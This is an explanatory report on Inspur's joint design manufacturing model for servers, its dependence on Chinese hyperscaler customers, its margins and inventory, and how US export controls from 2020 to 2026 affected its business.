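# Inspur as a server supplier to Chinese and US cloud companies

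## What is joint design manufacturing, and how does Inspur do it?

Inspur is a Chinese technology group from Jinan, in Shandong province, and one of the world's largest makers of servers, the computers that fill data centres. The parent company, Inspur Group, also sells cloud services and systems for cities and businesses. A subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., or Inspur Information (浪潮信息 in Chinese), runs the server business. It grew out of a computer-service company founded in 1983 and has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since June 2000. According to *亮剑 AI 算力浪潮之巅* (吕 and 丁, 2024), a study for the broker Minsheng Securities, Inspur Group is the subsidiary's controlling shareholder and Shandong's state-assets regulator has ultimate control. In its annual report for 2024, *2024 年年度报告* (浪潮信息, 2025), the subsidiary gives its English name as IEIT SYSTEMS and its computing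 brand as Yuannao (元脑), which appears in English as Metabrain. Servers and their parts brought in 99% of its revenue that year.

Much of that revenue comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Alibaba or Microsoft that run cloud or internet services on hundreds of thousands of servers or more. Inspur calls the way it works with them joint design manufacturing (JDM). It designs a server with the customer, then builds, delivers and services it.

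### What a server maker adds

The most expensive parts of a server come from other firms. Intel or AMD supplies the processors, and specialists supply the memory and storage. An AI server also holds accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, commonly eight in one box or dozens in one rack. The server maker supplies the circuit boards that connect these chips, the power supply, the cooling, and the firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine and lets operators control it remotely. It also has to get the parts in the right order. 吕 and 丁 count more than 45,000 kinds of material used in Inspur's factories, including nearly 2,000 kinds of motherboard and about 17,000 kinds of cable.

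Servers used to rely on fans for cooling. Nvidia's B200 accelerator runs at more than 1,000 watts, Tom's Hardware reported, and Nvidia's rack of 72 such chips comes with liquid cooling as standard. The server maker often has to work out where the pipes go and what happens when one leaks.

The industry numbers the stages of server assembly, and these levels matter for judging Inspur's claims. According to ServeTheHome's *How fast do you deploy?*, levels 1 to 9 cover building a single server, which is complete at level 10, with its operating system installed. At level 11, the factory puts the servers into a rack, adds switches, power distribution and cables, and tests the whole rack. Level 12 extends the testing to several racks working as a cluster.

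### OEM, ODM and JDM

An original equipment manufacturer (OEM), such as Dell, sells servers of its own design under its own brand. An original design manufacturer (ODM), such as Quanta or Wiwynn in Taiwan, designs and builds unbranded servers for large buyers. Market researchers call an ODM's direct sales to those buyers "ODM direct".

Inspur presents JDM as distinct from both the OEM and ODM models. In a 2021 article that Inspur commissioned from The Next Platform, Rong Shen, who ran the server product line, described it as combining the best elements of an OEM and an ODM. Lillian Wang, then head of Inspur's business with cloud providers, distinguished the three more sharply when Kennedy interviewed her through a translator in 2019 (*An Interview with Lillian Wang SVP and GM of Inspur CSP Business*). She said that an OEM offers a small range of branded products, an ODM delivers "simple L6"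 work (a partly assembled server), and JDM runs from the customer's first request to large-scale release.

| | OEM | ODM | JDM, as Inspur presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs | The seller, for a broad market | The ODM, often to the buyer's specification | Engineers from both sides |
| Who owns the design | The seller | Often the buyer | Depends on the contract; the partners publish some modules |
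| Who services the machines | The seller or its resellers | Mostly the buyer's own staff | A dedicated Inspur team |
| Who earns the margin | The seller takes a markup for brand and support | Mostly the chip makers; the ODM earns a thin fee | Mostly the chip makers; Inspur earns a thin fee |

Ownership of the design is the least settled part of JDM. AMAX (2024), a server builder that also describes its work as JDM, warns that the two sides need a clear agreement on intellectual property, and says they more often share it than assign it. John Wu, Inspur's chief technology officer, told The Next Platform in 2018 that the company did not expect extra payment for keeping designs confidential and earned its revenue from its labour. Inspur had little profit to give up, since most of the profit in a server already went to the makers of processors, memory and flash.

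Inspur's accounts support Wu's claim. In 2024 Inspur Information earned a gross margin of 16.07% on what it calls regional sales and 5.04% on "industry" sales. The industry channel brought in 84% of revenue, so it must contain most of the business with the internet giants, and 吕 and 丁 also blame those customers for the company's falling margin. Between 2023 and 2024, revenue rose 74% while the number of units sold hardly changed, so the average machine became far more expensive. Gross profit per unit rose from roughly 5,300 to 6,200 yuan, but it was a much smaller share of the price. 盖 and 邹 (2026) report in *全年营收高速增长，AI软硬件产品全面升级* that the overall gross margin fell again in 2025, to 4.88% on revenue of 164.8 billion yuan.

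### From request to repair

A JDM project starts with the customer's workload. A customer training image-recognition models wants many accelerators in each server, while one storing old photographs wants almost only disks. Wang said Inspur gives large customers their own supply, quality and service teams, so that the people who hear a customer's request keep working on the product.

Engineers from Inspur and the customer then jointly design the board layout, power and cooling, reusing existing modules where they can. Inspur builds a digital model of the machine before it builds a physical one. The first prototype can reach the customer three months after the request at the earliest, a figure Inspur gave both in 2019 and in its report for 2024.

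The next step is what Wang called a "grey release", the Chinese industry's term for a limited trial in live use, followed by a small batch. The design goes into volume production only once those machines have proved reliable. In 2019 Inspur said the whole development cycle took nine months. The Minsheng analysts gave eight months in 2024, down from a year and a half, and 浪潮信息 reports an average of seven, down from 18. The company calls this a 50% cut, but going from 18 months to seven is a 61% cut; 50% fits the older nine-month figure. All these times originate with Inspur, and they average over products that must differ considerably in difficulty.

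The supply of parts limits volume orders. Inspur's planning system takes in data from suppliers and main customers, and the company says it can produce a purchasing plan in eight hours and a production plan in six. Inspur also reports that orders now take five to seven days to deliver, down from 15, even though more than 95% of its business is custom work. Dolly Wu's 2018 slide deck from Inspur's US business, *Open Hardware Trends and Use Cases in the Hyperscale Datacetner*, already showed the same drop. A year later, Wang reported longer delivery times of seven to 15 days after the purchase order, down from 30.

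Building thousands of servers in a week requires having the parts in stock, so Inspur buys them ahead. At the end of 2024, its inventory stood at 40.6 billion yuan, 57% of its total assets. As an example of what such stock makes possible, 吕 and 丁 describe an order in December 2021, during the global chip shortage, when one of China's largest internet companies asked for 14,000 servers within four weeks and got them. But buying ahead also means that Inspur carries the risk if a customer changes its mind.

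The last stages are rack assembly, delivery and maintenance. Inspur's service platform is meant to predict failures. In Dolly Wu's diagram of the life cycle, the next generation of the design follows delivery and service.

Designing a server for one customer makes sense only for large orders. In *As Above, So Below* (2018), the analyst Shimmin compares it to asking Apple for a custom iPhone, which would be absurd for one phone but not for 2,000. He also notes that Inspur sometimes said JDM stood for "Joint Destiny Model".

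### How one design serves several buyers

Inspur can spread its engineering costs further when customers agree on a common rack design. The main standards come from the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook started in the United States in 2011, and Scorpio, a Chinese counterpart that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent began at about the same time. The Open Data Center Committee (ODCC) now runs Scorpio.

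In an ordinary rack, each server has its own power supply and fans. A Scorpio rack provides power, cooling and management centrally, and the servers, or nodes, slide into it. Dolly Wu claimed that Inspur's version used 15% less power, had half the failures and lowered total cost of ownership by 12%. These are a vendor's figures, given without test conditions. Baidu did publicly support the partnership. *Chinese web giants Baidu and Inspur target hyperscale data center efficiency* (Barker, 2016) reported that Baidu's US chief architect, Ali Heydari, presented the two companies' joint work on lowering data-centre costs at a Gartner conference.

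The two standards are physically incompatible. An OCP rack has slots 48 millimetres high, against 44.45 in a conventional one, so a node made for one buyer may need new metalwork for the next, but the electronics, which are the expensive part, can be reused. For example, DCD reported in 2018 that Baidu had commissioned a box with 16 GPUs about five years earlier for its driverless-car project, and Inspur built it to the Scorpio rules. Inspur then offered an OCP version to the rest of the world. It also used one motherboard, called San Jose, in three different OCP nodes, for jobs ranging from web search to telecom networks. In AIwire's *Inspur Goes for the Golden Hyperscale/AI Ring* (2018), Dolly Wu called such parts "building blocks".

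Hyperscalers have two reasons to let a supplier share designs they helped pay for. Wang told Kennedy that Inspur and its customers agree to release modules once they are mature, and that wider use makes them cheap. The Next Platform added that every large buyer wants more than one supplier, but not two incompatible kinds of machine in the same building. An open design lets a second factory make the same server. This benefits the customer more than it benefits Inspur, because a rival can take an Inspur design and sell it.

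### Ten thousand nodes in eight hours

Inspur's best-known demonstration of JDM is a delivery to Baidu's data centre in Shunyi, Beijing. In January 2019, Inspur announced that it had delivered more than 10,000 nodes there within eight hours (Inspur, 2019). DataCenterNews Asia reported that the delivery followed an urgent request from Baidu and that Inspur claimed it as a record.

The figure counts servers, but Inspur delivered them in racks that it had already assembled, cabled and tested at its factory, which is level 11 work. The crew in Shunyi had to uncrate each rack, fix it to the floor and plug in its power and network links. Inspur and Baidu had been deploying in units of 10 to 40 nodes since 2012. If those sizes still held, 10,000 nodes meant 250 to 1,000 racks. The crew would have installed one rack every half a minute to two minutes, rather than one server every three seconds.

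The eight hours exclude time in the factory. Delivery took 11 days from the order, and even that may understate how long the process takes, because Inspur and Baidu had set up a rolling forecast of demand in 2018. ServeTheHome assumed that Baidu had given some advance notice of such a large order, but still considered 11 days very fast because a single custom server from Dell took two weeks or more. Inspur also claims a capacity of 30,000 nodes a day, which looks like the eight-hour result multiplied by three.

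ServeTheHome asked readers who worked at US hyperscalers about the record. One said that their company had unofficially done more in a day. Another said the pace was fast for racks in a traditional data centre, but what they would expect of Baidu. Inspur had shown that it could meet the standard of the largest operators, which most server sellers never have to attempt.

### The X-MAN 4.0 rack

X-MAN 4.0, an AI rack that Baidu and Inspur launched in September 2019, is a better example of joint design than the Shunyi delivery, which was about logistics. The problem it was meant to address was that each maker's accelerator had its own shape and connections, and fitting a new one into a server typically took six to 12 months, according to Inspur's launch announcement (2019). Baidu, Facebook and Microsoft had led work within OCP on a common module for accelerators and a common baseboard to plug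 it into.

Inspur says X-MAN 4.0 was the first liquid-cooled rack to follow that standard. Each box held eight accelerators and a full rack held 32, with cables running directly between boxes to cut delays. Customers could change the baseboard to alter how the accelerators connected, and could use modules from different makers. The design had a long working life for AI hardware. Baidu used it to build a cluster of about a thousand GPUs in 2022, and the cluster supported the launch of its chatbot Wenxin Yiyan, according to BestHub's *How Baidu’s Kunlun Supernode Redefines AI Compute Density and Performance*.

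The trade press, including AIwire's *Inspur Takes OCP Beyond Hyperscalers*, reported that Inspur and Baidu developed the system jointly. In its own announcement, Inspur gave Baidu more of the credit. It said Baidu came up with the main ideas of the earlier X-MAN generations, including liquid cooling and the modular layout, and designed the first system to meet the new standard. It described itself as one of Baidu's "key partners" in the development. Inspur did help write the baseboard specification, which is real engineering. Even so, the two companies worked together roughly as a hyperscaler and an ODM do, with the customer supplying strong ideas and the manufacturer making them buildable.

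### Is it more than ODM work?

Wang's contrast assumes that ODMs deliver only half-finished servers, which is out of date and may never have been fair to the larger ones. Meta designs its AI servers in close cooperation with Quanta, Wiwynn and Foxconn, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How it works*. In a sponsored article in DIGITIMES in 2025, an executive at the firmware company AMI argued that Taiwan's ODMs had gone from passive manufacturers to helping define the product. AMI works with those firms and has reason to flatter them, but the description matches Meta's practice. Lenovo, an OEM, has moved into the same business with "ODM+", which ABI Research's *Lenovo’s ODM+ in the Context of Increasing EU Supply Chain Sovereignty* describes as collaborative design and manufacturing within one company.

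According to 吕 and 丁, the research firm IDC has called JDM an extension of the traditional ODM model, which seems about right. The differences are of degree. Inspur offers more of the chain under one contract than a basic ODM, including maintenance, and it also has a branded catalogue to sell to other customers. The dedicated teams and shared forecasts probably save time, though the only figures for how much come from Inspur. If JDM gave hyperscalers something no ODM could, Inspur ought to be able to charge more for it. Its gross margin of 5% suggests that either JDM offers no such advantage or the customers are strong enough to refuse to pay more.

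## Who were Inspur's largest customers, and how much did they depend on each other?

In 2025, Inspur Information's five largest customers accounted for 71% of its sales, and the largest alone accounted for 39%. The company doesn't name these customers in its accounts. Its executives and the trade press both name Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but the evidence on ByteDance is weaker.

### The Chinese customers

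Lillian Wang told Kennedy in a 2019 interview that JDM drew on ten years of serving China's largest cloud companies, which would put the start at about 2009. She also said Inspur launched its first rack-scale server in 2009. In a reply to China's securities regulator, 浪潮信息 (2019) said its rack servers had gone through five versions in seven years by 2016, which also implies a 2009 start. Neither source dates the first order from any particular customer.

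Baidu's purchases are the best documented. It was installing Inspur racks in small batches by 2012, and about a year later it commissioned the 16-GPU server for its driverless-car project. Dolly Wu told DCD that this machine had been "massively deployed" over the following five years. Baidu could pool its GPUs, which matters because training jobs use them in bursts and leave them idle in between. In 2016 Inspur equipped the data centre behind Baidu Brain, Baidu's neural-network system for recognising voices and faces. According to AIwire, Inspur claimed to have installed 10,000 nodes a day there, while Wu said 300 to 500 was normal for a conventional data centre. In 2017 the two companies jointly launched ABC, an AI appliance for training and running models. The Shunyi delivery and X-MAN 4.0 followed in 2019.

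DCD wrote in 2018 that Inspur dealt mostly with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and Wu told AIwire that one highly automated plant in China supplied all three. Neither report gives order sizes for Alibaba or Tencent or lists the models they bought.

Wang mentioned ByteDance only in passing. After naming Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba as customers, she added that there were "some others like Toutiao", ByteDance's news app. She probably meant that Toutiao was a customer too, but she was describing the size of the Chinese market and may have been including potential customers.

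### Was Inspur their main supplier?

In October 2018 Wu claimed that Inspur was the majority server supplier to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. She was trying to win American hyperscalers as customers at the time, and the claim was a good reference to offer them.

Market figures are consistent with Wu's claim but cannot confirm it, because a company can lead a national market without supplying more than half of any one buyer's machines. 浪潮信息 told the regulator that it shipped 8.19% of the world's servers in 2018, which made it third worldwide and first in China. Gartner's data also put it first in China. Testing the claim would take the three buyers' purchasing records. DCD's remark that Inspur dealt mostly with the web giants is about Inspur's dependence on its customers, which the accounts document much better.

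### Four customers and most of the revenue

Inspur Information's revenue grew from 7.3 billion yuan in 2014 to 12.7 billion in 2016 and 46.9 billion in 2018. The internet companies drove much of this growth, and their share of revenue rose by nearly 20 percentage points in 2017. The Next Platform, in its article commissioned by Inspur, put server revenue at $7.7 billion in 2020, more than three times the 2017 level, and attributed part of the growth to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Inspur Information's revenue was 69.6 billion yuan in 2022.

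The gross margin went the other way. It fell from 13.72% in 2016 to 10.58% in 2017. The regulator remarked that Inspur's margins were clearly below the average for similar companies, and asked why the 2016 figure had been relatively high and why the trend differed from theirs. Inspur put the fall in 2017 down to large internet customers, which bought in volume and had strong bargaining power. The bank sponsoring its share issue and its accountants judged the risk of another steep fall to be small, because the market was already fully competitive. That judgement did not last. The margin recovered to 11.82% in the first half of 2019, but was 10.0% in 2023, 6.9% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025. (A change in accounting explains a little of this: the figures from 2023 onwards count warranty costs as a cost of sales.)

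The table gives shares of annual sales and purchases, from the 2024 report by 浪潮信息 and from 浪潮信息's *2025 年年度报告* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest customer | 31.5% | 39.4% |
| Second customer | 21.9% | 11.5% |
| Third customer | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Fourth customer | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Fifth customer | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Five largest customers | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Largest supplier | 25.8% | 33.1% |
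| Five largest suppliers | 83.2% | 74.0% |

In both 2024 and 2025, Inspur's four largest customers together accounted for about 70% of sales, and the fifth for only about 2%. The four may be Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, but the sales figures don't confirm this. The largest customer may also have changed between the two years.

Inspur's overseas sales were 34.1 billion yuan in 2024, but all the customers outside its top five together bought only 29.7 billion yuan's worth. So at least one of the four largest customers must have made purchases that Inspur counted as overseas. The buyer could have been a foreign company or the foreign arm of a Chinese one.

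### What the largest customer is worth

Inspur Information's largest customer accounted for 39.37% of its sales in 2025, or 64.9 billion yuan. That was about 27 times the company's net profit of 2.41 billion yuan that year.

Inspur does not publish margins by customer, but its "industry" channel, which must contain most of the internet business, had a gross margin of 3.71%. At that rate, the largest customer contributed about 2.4 billion yuan of gross profit, roughly the same as the whole company's net profit. A 1% price cut for this customer would have cost Inspur 649 million yuan, or 27% of its net profit, before any tax saving. If the customer had left, Inspur would have stopped buying parts for that customer's servers, but it would still have had to pay for its factories and most of its 3.8 billion yuan of research.

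浪潮信息 (2023) reported that revenue fell by 29% to 24.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2023, and net profit fell by 66% to 325 million yuan. Without one-off items, profit was only 11 million yuan. The United States had put Inspur on its export blacklist in March, so customers' own spending decisions may not have been the main cause. But losing a large customer would have a similar effect on profit.

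### Who has the stronger hand?

A hyperscaler can move part of its next order to another manufacturer, and open designs make that easier. Inspur would need about 22 customers the size of its fifth-largest to replace its largest. The buyer therefore starts negotiations with an advantage.

Inspur's dependence on large customers affects payment terms as well as price. According to 浪潮信息's *关于配股申请文件反馈意见的回复* (2017), an earlier reply to the regulator, large customers mostly bought by tender and considered payment terms when choosing a winner. Internet companies paid 60 days after receiving the goods, while suppliers such as Intel mostly wanted payment in about 45 days. Because Inspur also needed roughly three months to buy parts and build the machines, each order tied up cash for about 140 days. Inspur borrowed to cover the gap, and its interest payments in 2015 were 93 million yuan, or 21% of net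 profit.

Inspur has little room to pass the pressure on to its suppliers, because it also buys from a few very large companies. Its two largest suppliers provided 60% of its purchases in 2025. The accounts do not name them, but they are probably makers of processors and accelerators.

Bargaining power probably explains only part of the falling margin, because the machines also kept getting more expensive. Revenue per unit sold rose again in 2025, from about 91,000 yuan to 126,000, while gross profit per unit stayed the same. Customers evidently pay Inspur for building the machines, and it earns almost nothing extra when the components inside become more valuable.

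Inspur and its customers depend on each other, though not equally. In 2019 Inspur told the regulator that customers rarely drop a server supplier once they have chosen one, because they care about security, reliability and service after the sale. That is a supplier's view, but Inspur's balance sheet provides some newer evidence. Contract liabilities, which are mainly money that customers have paid for goods they have not yet received, rose from 1.9 billion yuan at the start of 2024 to 19.5 billion at the end of 2025, when they equalled 42% of Inspur's inventory. Some customers are now in effect lending to Inspur, whereas in 2017 Inspur was in effect lending to its customers. Inspur does not identify the customers who paid early, but its 2025 report says that demand for AI had made some key parts scarce, and buyers may have been willing to pay in advance to secure them.

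### A route for Nvidia's accelerators

These relationships gave Inspur a strong position when its customers began buying AI hardware. Inspur already built servers for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and knew their rack designs, so a customer that wanted thousands of Nvidia chips could order them in servers that would fit its data centres.

These customers developed their own AI and rented computing power to other companies through their clouds, so a chip that Inspur sold to one of them might end up training a model for a much smaller firm. Inspur designed products for both uses. In 2018 it launched the NF5468M5, a GPU server for cloud providers, and the AGX-5, a machine for training large neural networks that it rated at 2 petaflops, or two thousand trillion operations a second. DCD gave Nvidia's Tesla as an example of a GPU that fitted the 16-GPU server derived from Baidu's.

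Inspur's lead in China and its work with the largest buyers make it very likely that it was one of the main channels for Nvidia's Chinese business, but how much of that business went through Inspur is harder to determine. Its 8.19% share of world shipments covers servers of every kind, with a storage server counted the same as a machine with eight accelerators. The revenue tables in its annual reports do not separate AI servers either.

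### The factories in California

Wang estimated that US customers made up more than 40% of the world market and Chinese customers 15–20%. Inspur therefore had to sell to US customers to keep growing at the same pace.

Inspur's earlier overseas business had mostly been supplying computers to a joint venture in Venezuela. The country ran short of foreign currency, and by the end of 2016 the venture owed Inspur 289 million yuan that it could not pay. Inspur's American business began with a plan to invest $10 million in a subsidiary that would run a server factory and a research centre. Inspur paid in the first $2 million in September 2015.

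Inspur Information's overseas revenue outside Venezuela rose from 63 million yuan in 2014 to 671 million in 2016. It reached 759 million in the first three months of 2017, nearly a fifth of the company's revenue for the quarter. Inspur attributed the rise mainly to the United States. Selling more in one quarter than in all of 2016 suggests a few bulk orders rather than a gradual build-up of small customers, but the figures do not identify the buyers.

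By 2018 Inspur had a working plant in Fremont, California, and was building a larger one in nearby Milpitas. Wu told AIwire that the Milpitas plant would copy the one in China that served Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and be able to make 250,000 servers a year. That is about a fifth of what Inspur Information sold worldwide in 2024. Silicon Valley wages were high, so robots would do much of the assembly. Wu said a person could fasten about 130 screws in an hour, and a robot could fasten the same number in eight minutes. She expected the robots to cut labour by 60%.

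The plant was partly finished when she said this, and Inspur planned to open it in 2019. The 250,000 servers were a capacity target, not evidence of orders. In 2019 Wang still described North America as a new market for Inspur. She said the company needed to build up its marketing and sales staff there and could not simply copy the Chinese version of JDM.

### Facebook and Microsoft

There is little evidence that either of these companies bought Inspur's servers in bulk. Inspur built machines to the specifications of Facebook's Open Compute Project (OCP), but any manufacturer can do that without having Facebook as a customer. Wu told DCD in 2018 that Facebook was the main user of OCP designs. She was promoting Inspur's new OCP range to companies that lacked Facebook's resources, and said a shortage of management software had held those companies back. Inspur may also have sold servers to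 Facebook, but her remarks don't settle whether it did, and Inspur's sales figures don't show how large any such business was or when it ended.

Microsoft has had several dealings with Inspur that could be mistaken for server purchases. It invested $20 million in the company in 2005. In 2016 the two announced a partnership around Windows Server 2016, under which Inspur put its products through Microsoft's certification. The certification assured other companies that Microsoft's software would run properly on Inspur's machines, but did not commit Microsoft to buying any.

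Inspur's participation in Project Olympus, Microsoft's open design project for data-centre servers, comes closer to showing that it had an American customer. Wu listed the project in 2018 among six such initiatives that Inspur had joined. A manufacturer hoping to supply Microsoft's own data centres would have had good reason to take part, but taking part does not show that Inspur won an order. When Wang named Inspur's customers among the world's seven largest cloud companies a year later, she named only the three Chinese ones. She may have been keeping an American customer confidential.

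This leaves no sound basis for estimating how much Microsoft bought or saying when and why it stopped. The US added Inspur to its Entity List in March 2023. The list restricts exports to a company, not purchases from it, so although the listing is an obvious possible reason for the end of Inspur's American sales, it did not directly prohibit them. Inspur Information's overseas revenue rose from 9.5 billion yuan in 2023 to 34.1 billion in 2024, but its revenue table does not break this down by country.

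## What did US restrictions change for Inspur and its customers in China?

The United States restricted Inspur in stages between 2020 and 2025, but only the last stage banned exports to the server business itself. Some measures covered specific chips, which nobody in China could then buy without a licence. Others covered specific companies, which could not receive American goods that other Chinese companies could still order. Inspur faced both kinds, while customers such as Alibaba faced only the limits on chips.

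### The measures in order

In June 2020 the US Defense Department put Inspur Group on a list of Chinese companies with alleged ties to the People's Liberation Army. The list did not restrict exports, so Intel and Nvidia could keep selling to Inspur. That November, President Trump barred Americans from owning shares in the listed companies.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send China any accelerator that reached two thresholds, or any server containing one. The first was a processing score of 4,800, roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a link to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a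 second and sold the chip in China as the A800, and did much the same to its faster H100 to make the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold, so the A800 and H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip.

Between these two chip rules, BIS added Inspur to the Entity List. *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) lists only one Inspur company, the parent Inspur Group Co., Ltd. BIS accused it of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. From 2 March 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send the parent anything under US export jurisdiction, including an ordinary server processor, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The entry also covered goods made abroad with certain American technology, so a supplier could not avoid the licence requirement by manufacturing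 in Taiwan.

Two years later, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) extended the ban to six subsidiaries from 25 March 2025: Inspur Information, its Beijing namesake, two Hong Kong companies, Inspur Software and Inspur Taiwan. BIS said they had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use. The terms were stricter than the parent's, with a policy of denial rather than a presumption of denial. BIS also listed eight other names for Inspur Information, including IEIT Systems. Goods already on their way had until 24 April to arrive.

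| Measure | Inspur companies named | Stated reason | What suppliers could no longer ship without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department list, June 2020 | Inspur Group | Ties to the Chinese military | Nothing |
| Chip rule, October 2022 | None | Military use of advanced computing | A100, H100 and similar chips, to anyone in China |
| Entity List, March 2023 | Inspur Group | Buying US goods for military modernisation | All US-controlled goods, to the parent |
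| Chip rule, October 2023 | None | Military use of advanced computing | A800 and H800 as well, to anyone in China |
| Entity List, March 2025 | Inspur Information and five others | Supercomputers for military use | All US-controlled goods, to the six subsidiaries |

The last row matters most for joint design. In 2025, Alibaba could buy H20s whenever BIS allowed them into China, but Inspur Information needed its own licence to receive them. Alibaba also could not buy the chips and hand them to Inspur for assembly, because BIS controls transfers within a country when a company on the Entity List is involved.

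### Two years of open subsidiaries

The first listing left out the company that builds the servers. Freifeld and Nellis (2023), in *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest U.S. curbs on China’s Inspur*, reported for Reuters that Nvidia, AMD and others spent the following days trying to work out whether they had to stop selling to Inspur's subsidiaries. On 10 March 2023, Leonard and King (2023), in *US Races to Close Loophole in Ban on China Tech Firm Inspur*, reported for Bloomberg that companies such as Intel could still supply the affiliates, but that the Commerce Department aimed to restrict them within weeks.

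The US took two years to extend its restrictions from Inspur to its subsidiaries. The law firm Fredrikson notes that BIS later blamed the Biden administration for leaving the subsidiaries free to acquire what the parent could not. The China newsletter Sinocism called the gap a known loophole and asked why officials had refused to close it.

How much American companies sold through this gap is less certain. In March 2025, Reuters could not immediately establish whether Nvidia and AMD still supplied the subsidiaries, and Nvidia declined to comment (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*). Inspur denied July 2024 reports that Nvidia was working with it on the B20, a new chip for China (DIGITIMES, *News tagged Inspur*).

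### Replies from Jinan and Beijing

After the 2023 listing, Inspur Information told a Chinese reporter that it was still assessing the situation and holding meetings about whether its supply chain was stable, according to the broker uSMART. Inspur Group did not immediately respond to Reuters after the 2025 listings.

The Chinese government was more forthright. The foreign ministry called American use of export lists "typical hegemonic behavior" and a violation of international law (Global Times, *FM vows to take 'necessary measures' to protect firms' interests*, 2025). The commerce ministry warned of damage to global supply chains (Zhong, *US blacklisting of more Chinese firms threatens global supply chains*, 2025). These protests did not change the listings. China had more success with the next measure because by then it had something to offer in exchange.

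### The affiliates rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule that removed the need to name each subsidiary. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that export restrictions would apply to any non-US company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. A new Inspur subsidiary in Hong Kong or Singapore would thus be restricted from the day it opened. ArentFox Schiff points out that the rule exempted US companies. It therefore did not cover a subsidiary in California.

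The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed in exchange to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China made a matching two-month extension. As of December 2026, a foreign subsidiary of Inspur that BIS has not named is therefore outside the ban, but this is certain for only about another month.

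BIS tightened the limits on chips again with a rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that such chips now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered users. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to prevent Chinese companies from getting remote access to chips they cannot import. The rule affects Inspur's customers whether or not Inspur built the servers.

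### Sales after the listings

Inspur Information's revenue fell by 46% in the first quarter of 2023, to 9.4 billion yuan, according to its results in 中国证券报 (2023). The Entity List listing is unlikely to have been the main cause, because it did not cover Inspur Information and took effect when two thirds of the quarter had passed. Hesitant suppliers may have made the fall worse in March. Revenue recovered in the second half of the year, when it was about 18% higher than a year earlier.

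| | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Gross margin | Inventory at end of period (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65.9 | –5% | 10.0% | 19.1 |
| 2024 | 114.8 | +74% | 6.9% | 40.7 |
| 2025 | 164.8 | +43% | 4.9% | 46.5 |
| January–September 2026 | 129.3 | +7% | 8.6% | 118.7 |

The growth also continued after the October 2023 chip rule. Inspur's customers could still buy the H20, and Inspur more than doubled its inventory in the following year.

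The 2025 listing should have hurt much more, since it applied to the server maker and to every American part. 浪潮信息 reported revenue of 46.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025, up 165%, but that quarter ended six days after the listing. Revenue fell 29% in the second quarter, to 33.3 billion yuan, which was still about a third more than a year earlier. By the fourth quarter, it was back up to 44.1 billion.

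Inspur cannot have managed this from its stockpile alone. Its inventory at the end of 2024 was worth about a quarter of its 2025 cost of sales. It bought about 162 billion yuan of goods in 2025, mostly from its two largest suppliers. In 2019, when Inspur still named its suppliers, the top two were Intel and Nvidia's Singapore arm, according to uSMART. If they were still the top two in 2025, they needed either licences or a buyer that was not on the list. Some purchases will have been made before 25 March, and some of the parts were Chinese. Inspur Information also reports adding nine subsidiaries in 2025. It is not known whether any of them bought American chips, but new subsidiaries make a list of names hard to keep up to date.

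An indirect sign that American accelerators still mattered came in the third quarter of 2025, when Inspur's revenue fell by 1.6%. A note on 浪潮信息 from the broker Kaiyuan Securities attributed the fall mainly to fears of a possible backdoor in Nvidia's H20, which had made internet companies hold back orders. If the analysts were right, Inspur's sales depended on an Nvidia chip several months after BIS had barred Inspur from receiving it. This was the analysts' judgement, however, and Inspur did not confirm it. The risk section of Inspur's 2025 report mentions trade restrictions by "some countries" without naming the United States.

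The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because prices rose so much. *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%，单季营收、净利环比也下滑* (文, 2026) reported net profit of 3.93 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 165%, while revenue rose only 7%. Analysts cited in 中财网's *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026) attributed part of the second-quarter profit to components Inspur had bought before their prices rose. That gain faded, and third-quarter profit was 58% lower than the second quarter's. The improved margin therefore comes partly from gains on component prices, which may not recur.

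Inspur's inventory reached 118.7 billion yuan in September 2026, more than double the level in June and over two and a half times the quarter's revenue. Customers had paid for much of it in advance. A financial press article on Inspur Information (浪潮信息) reports contract liabilities of 77.1 billion yuan, equal to 65% of inventory, and predicts large deliveries. Scarce memory and rising prices are enough to explain why Inspur held so much, though fear of further restrictions would also be a reason.

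### From Gaudi2 to Chinese accelerators

Inspur's first alternative to Nvidia was another American chip, Intel's Gaudi2. Intel launched it in China in July 2023, four months after the parent's listing, and Inspur offered a server with eight of them because the subsidiary could still buy from Intel. DIGITIMES noted that Intel had chosen to launch it when buyers expected Washington to restrict Nvidia's A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule that restricted those chips set its processing limit below Gaudi2's score, so the alternative was available for only about three months.

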